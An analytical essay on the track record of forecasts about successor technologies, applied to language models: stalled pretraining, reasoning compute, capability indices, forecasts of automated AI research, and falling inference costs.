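The US Department of Defense paid for a broader check by the Tauri Group, a consultancy. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the group first verified 310 forecasts. It then extended the work, drawing 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, of which it could verify 1,055. It scored each one on whether the event happened and how close it came to the predicted date.

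*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only two had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when.

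EUV and HAMR fit the finding about experts very well, since the engineers were right about the technology and wrong by 14 years about the date. Intel's forecast of 30 GHz processors and the disk industry's 2014 roadmap fit less well. Both were numerical extrapolations, and both were wrong by a factor of about five or more. Short horizons did not help much either. The first target for cellulosic ethanol was only three years away when Congress set it. In May 2017 Seagate expected HAMR drives in late 2018, but they took six years longer.

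The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) offers a reason why short forecasts usually do better. It describes short-term forecasts, which look up to five years ahead, as resting on technologies whose critical elements are already mostly understood. The cellulosic ethanol forecast had a three-year deadline but lacked that basis, because nobody in 2007 understood how to run a cellulosic ethanol factory.

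Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. Every dated forecast in the table expected the successor too early. Selection must explain part of the difference, because successors that arrive early make less interesting stories than those that disappoint. But successor forecasts may also be more optimistic than most, because the people who make them often need money for the successor and their customers badly want the trend to continue.

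Open Philanthropy is sceptical about how much we can learn from such studies. Old forecasts are often too vague to score and seldom state how confident the forecaster was. There is usually no simple baseline either, so nobody can tell whether a 45 per cent success rate reflects skill or easy questions. Open Philanthropy also finds Fye and colleagues' baseline of random guesses unconvincing. These are good reasons not to treat any single percentage as a general rule. It is easier to believe that short-range forecasts do better, because they leave less time for something unexpected to happen.

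### Steps and waits

In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues tested S-curves and other formulas on 804 yearly observations of the performance of 25 technologies in six markets. They scored each formula by how well it predicted data they had held back.

A model called Step And Wait, in which performance stays level for a while, jumps, and then stays level again, outperformed the S-curves. Models of steady exponential growth also did badly. Neither Moore's law nor its equivalent for disks held for every technology, even within a single market. These results call for some caution because the researchers invented Step And Wait, although they did give the older formulas the same extra information.

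If progress usually comes in steps, a few flat years are weak evidence that a technology has reached its limit. The next jump may come from the incumbent, as it did when immersion revived optical lithography. A forecaster who names a successor during a plateau may therefore be writing off a technology that will improve again.

Sood and colleagues also point out that a popular "law" can have more than one version. People quote Moore's law as a doubling every year or every 18 months. Over ten years, the first version gives an improvement of more than 1,000 times and the second about 100 times, so it is easy to decide afterwards that the law held.

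### What a forecaster could have checked

The table below sorts the fourteen predicted successors by two facts that could be known when the forecast was made. The first is whether customers could already buy the technology or use it routinely. The second is whether it needed only a few new parts and could use existing plants and skills.

| Known when the forecast was made | Successors | Entered wide use | Clearly restored the measure |
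|---|---|---|---|
| Already on sale or in regular use | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Not yet on sale | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Few new parts, existing plants and skills | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Many new parts or an unfamiliar process | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The four already on sale, multicore chips and the three drug-discovery tools, all spread quickly, but none restored the measure that people were worried about. A product that works today was usually developed for a problem somebody could already solve, such as running many tasks at once or screening more compounds. But the stalled measure depended on something else, such as steps that cannot run in parallel or the quality of laboratory tests.

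When Seagate and others backed perpendicular recording, it was not yet on sale, but it had a strong laboratory demonstration and few parts still had to be developed. A forecaster who considered only finished products would have missed the best successor in the list.

Existing factories and skills don't guarantee success. The 157 nm programme kept most of the optical industry's methods but failed because it lacked affordable lens crystals. Cellulosic ethanol is chemically the same as the corn ethanol that American distillers were already selling, but that didn't make it easier to get sugar out of corn stalks. One missing part can be enough to stop a project, as with IBM's Josephson computer, which had excellent switches but no reliable cache.

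Successors that were missing many parts did not always fail, though. EUV was missing more than almost any other successor and is now indispensable, and HAMR also arrived eventually. Missing parts predict delay better than failure, at least when the industry has enough money and few alternatives.

It also matters whether an incumbent's predicted limit came from physics or from current practice. The limits on processor heat and on the size of magnetic grains came from physics, and both took effect roughly when experts said they would. The limit predicted for optical printing reflected the practice of the 1970s and was far too pessimistic. Hubbert's estimate of American oil also rested on current practice, but the decline it predicted lasted long enough that a bet on a quick recovery would have failed.

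Correctly identifying a technology's limit doesn't help predict how well its replacement will do. Perpendicular recording, multicore chips and HAMR were all responses to physical limits, with very different results.

People sorting these cases today know how they ended, so they may be inclined to describe the failures as having had more missing parts. The conditions also overlap too much to tell from fourteen cases which one matters most. New Space Economy reports that the Defense Department's analysts could not build a model to predict a forecast's accuracy from its attributes, even with more than a thousand forecasts.

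### What to expect in late 2024

A forecaster in late 2024 would have had almost the same record, with HAMR drives just starting to ship in volume. That record suggested roughly even odds that a new successor would come into wide use at some point, if nothing else was known about it. The odds of restoring the original measure were much lower, at about one in ten based on the table, though one in five would have been a fair estimate after allowing for forgotten successes.

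The forecaster should then have asked what the successor still lacked. If it existed only in the laboratory and needed several inventions at once, it would probably miss its date by more than ten years. If customers could already buy it and it ran on equipment the industry already owned, it would probably be in wide use within a few years. Reasoning compute, the proposed successor to ever-larger pretraining, was already on sale and ran on existing equipment.

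The record also gave little reason to write off the older technology. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, a short essay, points out that people expected railways to replace horses, but passengers and goods still had to get to the station. The number of horses in Britain grew until 1905. The most likely outcome for a successor of this second kind was therefore quick adoption and large gains on some measure close to the stalled one, while the older method kept improving for longer than its critics expected.

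## Language models: from larger pretraining to reasoning compute

For years developers improved language models mainly by pretraining bigger ones on more text. In late 2024 several of them reportedly found that the latest increase in scale had brought less improvement than they expected. OpenAI was already selling o1, its first reasoning model, and reasoning compute became the most commonly named successor. The best models have since improved more than twice as fast as before on a broad public index of capability. But developers have also resumed scaling up pretraining, so the faster improvement can't all be attributed to reasoning compute.

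### The scaling trend and the reports of a stall

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues measured how a language model's error in predicting text, known as its loss, falls as developers spend more computation on pretraining. The relation was close to a power law:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Using ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, and using a hundred times cuts it by about 21 per cent. Small drops in loss came with large gains in what models could do, so developers kept paying for more compute. OpenAI used roughly a hundred times more training compute for each numbered generation of GPT. But the formula predicts only loss, and no equally reliable formula linked loss to usefulness.

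In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg then reported disappointing results at Google and Anthropic as well. Headlines that autumn declared scaling dead, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that there was no wall.

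Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company that year, made the best-known statement about the stall at a conference in December. He said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet to train on. He named agents, artificially generated data and more computation at inference as possible successors.

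OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5, and many users found it disappointing. Josh You, a data analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model from Anthropic, and saw that as "a big disaster".

### o1 and the forecasts made for it

OpenAI had released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024, two months before the reports about Orion. The company said o1's results improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to work on each problem. On a 2024 qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems on average and o1 solved 74 per cent.

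When o1 launched, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that it thought for seconds and that the company was aiming for versions that would think for hours, days or even weeks, but he gave no date. Forecasts with dates came later and were mostly about when the easy gains would run out.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gave the most detailed forecast. Before reasoning models, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which covers everything after pretraining. In Epoch AI's example, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. The new reinforcement learning methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, so the total cost falls from $202 million to $22 million.

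Reasoning training could grow quickly because it started so small. Tripling a $2 million budget costs an extra $4 million, while tripling a $200 million budget costs an extra $400 million. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a $2 million budget would reach $200 million in eight months, and further increases would then cost about as much as increases in pretraining. In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore judged that the current growth probably could not last "much more than a year", which implies a slowdown around the end of 2026.

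*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, similarly predicted that progress in capability would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' compute spending.

### Capability since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests of AI models into one scale. It puts Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 at 150, and other models' scores follow from how they did on tests they share. These scores come from data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026:

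| Model | Released | ECI | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | not reasoning |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | not reasoning |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | not reasoning |
| o1 | December 2024 (full version) | 142.7 | reasoning |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | not reasoning |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | reasoning |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | reasoning |
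| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | reasoning |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | reasoning |

Straight lines fitted to the scores of record-setting models rise by 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 points a year for models with it. If the slower trend had continued, models would have reached the score o1 set in December 2024 in about April 2026.

No model released between Claude Fable 5 and mid-August 2026 beat its score, and by the end of August the trend line had risen to about 2.5 points above that score. The gap is within the 90 per cent range that Epoch AI calculated, and GPT-4 held the record for almost a year, so one summer without a new record is weak evidence of a new slowdown.

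A different measure comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b × log t)))

Here t is the time a human expert needs, and a and b are the values that best fit the model's successes and failures. The 50 per cent time horizon is the value of t at which the chance of success is one half. For GPT-5 it was 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The figure measures task difficulty by the time a human expert needs, and GPT-5 is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

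Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that growth has since been closer to tenfold a year, which is a doubling about every three and a half months. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February, was about 12 hours.

The tests then became too easy. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Evidence for the longer tasks below that level is also thin, since METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

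METR released a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models did much worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

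The weakness on judgement matters because most of the evidence for a speed-up comes from mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can therefore easily use the problems for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures and compared how well they predicted later models. Progress had accelerated on the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. On those three, fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

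The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts at an unusual programming problem without outside tools, a setting that developers have not trained for much. Its data also start only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change would be hard to detect.

The date of the acceleration is also uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the break in the ECI at April 2024, five months before o1. Even without reasoning models, the record rose by almost 8 points between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October. Developers were therefore still improving ordinary models during the months when the stall was supposedly beginning.

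### Had pretraining stalled?

People who believe that pretraining had stalled can point to reports of weak results from three competing companies, all of which then put more effort into reinforcement learning. A plausible explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate human text, and a bigger model may lower its loss by memorising more obscure facts without becoming much better at solving problems. Good text is limited, so later additions to a training set may also be worse than earlier ones.

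The opposing argument is that developers had not yet tried the next large increase. Epoch AI found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. GPT-4.5 used more, but outside estimates put the increase at around tenfold, compared with a hundredfold for earlier generations. Since returns depend on the logarithm of compute, a tenfold increase is only half a generation of scaling.

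GPT-4.5 also scored better on the ECI than its reputation suggests. It was about 2 points above the trend line for models without reasoning and 11 points above GPT-4. GPT-4 was 8 to 13 points above the versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI offered in 2023. The comparison is rough, partly because GPT-4.5 benefited from two years of improvements in training methods. But on this index, GPT-4.5 was no worse than the pretraining trend would predict. It disappointed users largely because o1 had already scored 5 points higher.

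A shortage of chips explains much of the pause. According to You's estimate in Transformer, OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics processors at the start of 2025. A pretraining run a hundred times larger than GPT-4's would have required about 10^27 arithmetic operations and occupied around half of those chips for three months. OpenAI also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Training a model a hundred times larger every two years would require a developer to expand its computing capacity tenfold each year, which You considered unrealistic.

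GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the first time OpenAI had reduced training compute from one generation to the next. Epoch AI attributes this to better returns on post-training and a lack of time. Scaling up post-training took many experiments and a lot of carefully prepared data, both of which were harder to manage with a very large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic was winning customers for its coding models, and the public had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore applied as much post-training as it could to a smaller model and released it in August 2025.

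The estimate covers only the final training run. Total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. If OpenAI used a larger model to write training data for GPT-5, it is also unclear whether the larger model's compute should count.

Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is evidence against relying on size alone. It was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer, but did not clearly beat its smaller rivals. Its ECI score of 146.9 in July 2025 was slightly below that of OpenAI's o3, then three months old.

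The evidence fits a chip shortage better than a true limit. Pretraining grew slowly in 2023 and 2024 because chips were scarce, and then because reasoning gave better value for the same money. Developers had moved their money to reasoning, which resembles the self-fulfilling forecasts that Christensen described. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, predicted in 2025 that the money would move back, writing that pretraining "isn't dead, it's just waiting for reasoning to catch up".

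### Larger pretraining returns

Pretraining compute began to grow again within months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 both came out in November 2025, and outsiders estimate that they used about 8 to 15 times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. Neither company has confirmed a figure. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, attributed Gemini 3 Pro's gains to better pretraining and post-training, and said there were no walls in sight. Google had an interest in promoting the model, but it did score 7 points higher on the ECI than the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro released five months earlier.

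Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Outsiders estimate that its training took around 10^27 operations, roughly 50 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the score rose about as much in two months as it had previously risen in six or more. The company attributed the gain to human research and declined to give details.

Nine days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a model from a smaller size class, and its score was back on the old trend line. If Mythos's gain had come entirely from a training method that suited any model, Opus 4.7 might have shared it. The difference suggests that Mythos's size contributed, although Anthropic may not have had time to apply the same methods to both models.

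In autumn 2025, You had just argued that pretraining wasn't finished, but still expected no pretraining run of 10^27 operations until 2027. If the estimate for Mythos is about right and most of it was pretraining, one took place at least a year sooner.

Outsiders who have studied plans for data centres expect compute to keep growing. By one estimate, developers could pretrain models with about 900 times GPT-4's compute between 2028 and 2030. After that, growth would slow unless AI companies could pay for much larger systems. The forecast relies on chips and buildings already on order, so the amount of compute is easier to predict than the capability that will result.

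### A lucky escape or a dependable pattern

Reasoning models arrived just as gains from pretraining seemed to be slowing, and observers have drawn opposite lessons from the timing. Some think AI developers narrowly escaped a slowdown, so progress may well falter when reasoning models reach their own limit. Others think researchers turn to a new approach whenever the old one gives diminishing returns, and will keep doing so.

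The rapid spread of reasoning models gives the second reading some support. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after o1, and Google released a reasoning version of Gemini the next day. If OpenAI had not built o1, someone else would probably have built a similar model before long. Training a model to work through problems was also a fairly obvious idea, though turning it into a product took considerable work.

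A general rule that a successor always appears is hard to defend. American oil output fell for 38 years before fracking revived it, and nothing has restored the old growth in single-processor speed. Progress in language models also depended less on a successor than it seemed to. Larger pretraining had stalled mainly because of a shortage of chips, and new data centres were already under construction. Without reasoning models, progress would probably have been slower in 2025 and then partly recovered when those data centres opened.

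### Automated research and continual learning

People in the field now most often name automated AI research as the successor. In this approach, AI systems do a growing share of the work of designing and training better ones. Its advocates expect it to speed up every method, including pretraining. If each improved system produced the next one faster, the result would be recursive self-improvement.

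METR sent staff to work inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 to measure how far this had gone. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their main result is that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the preceding year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up in October 2026 came from AI, but considers that figure very uncertain.

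When METR included models from all developers, the increase was only 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports that the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests. Public models on Epoch AI's index fit a straight line fairly well up to June 2026, so the extra acceleration shows up mainly in models that Anthropic had not released.

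Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the information METR found most useful, to avoid helping competitors. METR had seen data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each, which anyone would need to judge how much each had contributed.

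Forecasters have nevertheless begun to give dates for the automation of AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but acknowledges that the estimates may be wrong or that some bottleneck may intervene.

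Recent forecasts of this kind have underestimated the pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If 80 per cent of a 1.9-fold increase came from AI, then AI sped up progress by about 1.7 times. Such underestimates are unusual in this history, where every dated forecast of a successor's arrival was too early.

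Judgement is the obstacle most clearly visible from outside. Researchers have to choose which experiments are worth running, and METR's staff had no use for the tests that models designed. Automated research might speed up progress a good deal even if models lack this judgement, since much of the work is writing and running code. But for Todd's forecast of nearly full automation by the end of 2027 to come true, models would have to acquire it within about a year.

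Continual learning is another proposed successor. Today's models learn almost everything during training and then stay fixed, so they can repeat a mistake unless someone gives them notes. A continual learner would keep improving from its own experience. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test built around a complicated board game, and the first results suggested that models struggle to get better by playing. Unlike automated research, which several companies already use, continual learning still lacks a convincing demonstration.

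### Scoring reasoning compute

Pretraining did not reach a limit in late 2024, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. Pretraining compute grew more slowly for a time, but the top score on the ECI kept rising, and larger models brought further gains once developers had the chips to train them. Sutskever's argument about the supply of text may still prove right, since he gave no date for the end of pretraining.

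Reasoning compute came into wide use almost immediately. Paying customers could use o1 on the day OpenAI announced it, and by August 2025 even free ChatGPT users had access to a reasoning model. Nobody had predicted when it would arrive, so any delay can't be measured.

Reasoning compute also more than doubled the old rate of improvement. From September 2024 to October 2025, before the larger pretrained models arrived, the record among reasoning models rose from 136.6 to 150.3 on the ECI. Of the fifteen successors, reasoning compute is the second to revive the measure it was meant to, after perpendicular recording, and the only one to raise growth well above its earlier rate. Since November 2025, gains have come from both reasoning compute and larger pretraining, much as chipmakers have used EUV together with multiple patterning. The result is weaker for tasks that a computer can't mark,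 and it leaves out what the extra computation costs each time someone uses the model.

The forecasts about what would come next have a mixed record so far:

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Epoch AI | reasoning training cannot keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year | developers publish too little to check |
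| September 2025 | Epoch AI | GPT-6 will use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5 | probably right, going by outside guesses |
| autumn 2025 | Josh You, in Transformer | no pretraining run of 10^27 operations until 2027 | probably wrong by a year or more |
| early 2026 | *METR Time Horizons* | progress slows in 2026 or 2027 | no clear slowdown yet |
| November 2026 | Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may be close to automating it by the end of the year | open |

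Todd's forecast will be easier to score than most in this history because he named a company and two dates. Deciding what counts as leading research will be difficult, and Anthropic holds most of the data.

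## Whether cheaper reasoning can carry the trend

Reasoning models raised their scores largely by writing more before they answer, which adds to the cost of every answer. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, argued in October 2025 that this makes reasoning compute a far more expensive successor than it first appeared. His critics reply that the expense is temporary because the price of any given capability falls so fast. Estimates of the yearly fall in AI prices range from 40 per cent to over 90 per cent, largely because studies measure different prices.

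### A cost that returns with every answer

Developers charge for language models by the token, a chunk of text that is usually a few letters or a short word. Reasoning also consists of tokens, so a model that reasons for thirty times as long costs about thirty times as much to run on the same question. A developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over all its customers, but it pays for running the model with every answer. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning added about 1 per cent to the cost of training the first reasoning models, while their best results took about thirty times as much computation per answer.

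Ord estimated how much of the improvement came from longer answers by comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed Anthropic had built it from. Users can choose how long Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasons, and its scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Ord used that relationship to estimate what the new model would score if it wrote no more than the old one. He attributed any advantage it still had at that length to better training, and the rest to longer reasoning.

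| Test | Gain at the old answer length (percentage points) | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice for a US Olympiad qualifying exam) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These shares measure how much of the gain a user has to pay for again with each question. They don't mean that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have gained 45 points just by writing thirty times as much, because its successor needed reinforcement learning to learn to use long reasoning productively.

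These figures also come from a single pair of models, and they assume a straight-line trend, which no score can follow past 100 per cent. Longer reasoning still accounts for most of the gain if a curve is used instead. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had split the credit about evenly between training and longer reasoning, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched off to measure the effect of training. But even with reasoning off, the model wrote about twice as much as its predecessor, so their estimate for training includes some of the benefit of length.

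Ord's forecast relied on two graphs that OpenAI published when it launched o1. They plot accuracy on the AIME exam against computation, one for reinforcement learning and one for inference. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but each seems to cover about a hundredfold increase. Over that range, more inference raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 per cent, and more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent. The second line is roughly half as steep, and on a logarithmic scale that means twice as many factors of ten for the same gain:

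gain from n times as much inference ≈ gain from n² times as much reinforcement learning

A developer needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match 100 times as much inference. Ord found that OpenAI's later training curve for o3 roughly fitted this relationship.

The poor exchange rate hardly mattered while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the training budget. But once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached that point.

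Ord estimated that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. For xAI, that would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips in its data centre with five entire data centres. He therefore expected perhaps one more cheap jump beyond GPT-5. After that, he expected further gains from compute to come mostly from longer reasoning.

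Capability has since kept rising without the slowdown Ord expected, but this is not a clean test of his forecast. He had also assumed that pretraining had stalled, and larger pretrained models began to arrive the following month.

### Larger tasks and costlier answers

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that a rising cost per task does not necessarily mean reasoning is getting less economical, because the tasks may be larger. A model uses more tokens on a day's programming than on an exam question, just as a person would need more time. Greenblatt proposes measuring AI's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task.

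Suppose a programmer charges $100 an hour and a model can do a one-hour job for $5. If the next model does a ten-hour job for $50, the cost per task has risen tenfold but is still 5 per cent of the programmer's fee. If the ten-hour job instead costs $500, the share has risen to half, and another tenfold rise in that share would make the programmer cheaper. Only the $500 case fits Ord's worry about a gain that developers cannot keep repeating.

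Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The graphs in the essay use invented figures to illustrate the difference between sustainable and unsustainable progress, so they are not evidence of which kind occurred. One reader suggested checking whether inference costs were doubling faster than the length of the tasks that models can complete.

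The distinction does little to weaken Ord's analysis of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because both models were given the same tests, and a competition problem does not become a larger task when a model writes thirty times as much about it. The distinction is a stronger objection to Ord's forecast, since much of the later progress consisted of completing longer jobs.

Jean-Stanislas Denain replied to Ord in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). Denain agrees that reasoning models' gains come largely from longer outputs and that harder tasks can be expensive at first, but estimates that the price of a fixed capability falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. A job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $2,000 two years later at the slower rate, or $500 at the faster one. At these rates, the thirtyfold extra cost of the first reasoning models would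 disappear in about one and a half to two years.

Several kinds of improvement make reasoning cheaper. Developers can use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the written reasoning of a large one. Better software reduces the computation needed for each token, newer chips do that computation more cheaply, and models learn to reach the same answer in fewer tokens.

Denain also thinks Ord's evidence about reinforcement learning is too thin to support a figure like 10,000. The o1 graphs have few points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently when it cost so little. In one study of training methods, an improved method had more than twice the slope of a common older one. A gain of that size would make reinforcement learning about as productive as inference on Ord's scale. But the study used much less computation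 than o1, so it shows that the exchange rate can change a lot, not what the rate is now.

Denain does not assume that prices will keep falling at this rate. Models below a certain size may be unable to handle a wide range of long tasks, however good their training. Distilled models also tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on standard tests, so price studies that use those tests may exaggerate how fast useful work is getting cheaper.

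### What the price studies measure

The price of a task has two parts:

cost of a task = tokens used × price per token

An earlier study by Epoch AI, from 2025, found that the token price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, and by a factor of 40 for GPT-4's level on PhD-level science questions. Because the study tracked token prices, it missed any change in how much a model writes. Denain no longer considers it ideal evidence because it does not account for reasoning models and may be especially vulnerable to models having seen the test questions in training.

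Later work took different approaches. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used to get the cost of running a whole test. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index like those statistical agencies use, covering hundreds of models and adjusting for their capability.

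| Study | What it measures | Period | Fall per year | Price after a year, starting from $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Lowest token price for a given score | about three years to 2025 | 9 to 900 times | $0.11 to $11 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a test, among models with the best value for money | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times | $10 to $20 |
| Roodman | Lowest cost per question for a given score | 2023 to 2026 | 13 times | about $8 |
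| Zhu | Average list price per token at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times | $60 |

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes of the falling cost. They used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition between hosting companies should keep prices close to costs. The cost of using these models on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. Chips of a given performance became about 30 per cent cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of about 1.4. They attribute the remaining factor of about 3 to progress in algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data and distillation.

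Prices fell faster across all models than across open-weight models alone, probably because competition reduced profit margins on closed models. The difference was small on GPQA Diamond, where prices fell by a factor of 5.3 a year with closed models included and 4.6 without them, but large on OTIS Mock AIME, where the factors were 11.7 and 4.7. The open-weight rate is the better guide to future prices, since a company can give up its margin only once, while chips and algorithms can improve repeatedly. All these estimates are imprecise. The 90 per cent interval for AIME runs from a factor of 5 to 26 a year, and the data on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, are too sparse to show that prices fell.

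The cost of a capability falls fastest when the capability is new. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of a newly reached score falls by a factor of 75 a year, but by a factor of only 4.7 a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because a company can briefly charge a premium for something no rival offers. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7 for the lowest. An average over newer capabilities will therefore show a faster fall.

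The decline in cost is also uneven. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), Epoch AI's cost figures for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little from 2025 until they dropped sharply in mid-2026. Sood and colleagues found a similar pattern of waits and sudden steps in other technologies.

### Faster than batteries and electricity

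Roodman and Bye calculate that AI's price has fallen four times faster than the price of DNA sequencing and 54 times faster than the price of electricity. These ratios compare proportional rates of decline. A technology whose price falls four times faster takes a quarter of the time to become ten times cheaper. Starting from AI's rate of 13 times a year, the ratios give these times:

| Technology | AI's rate as a multiple | Time to become ten times cheaper |
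|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | 1 | 11 months |
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 3.6 years |
| Computing, up to 2001 | 6 | 5.4 years |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 16 years |
| Electricity, up to 1973 | 54 | 48 years |

The battery figure is easy to check, because TechSpot reports a hundredfold fall between 1991 and 2024, or tenfold every sixteen and a half years. But the comparison covers only a few early years of commercial AI and much longer periods for the other technologies. The detailed AI data begin in 2023, and the computing series stops before graphics processors took over much of the most demanding computation. The figures support the claim that AI is getting cheaper unusually fast, though they cannot show that it will keep doing so for as long as the other technologies did.

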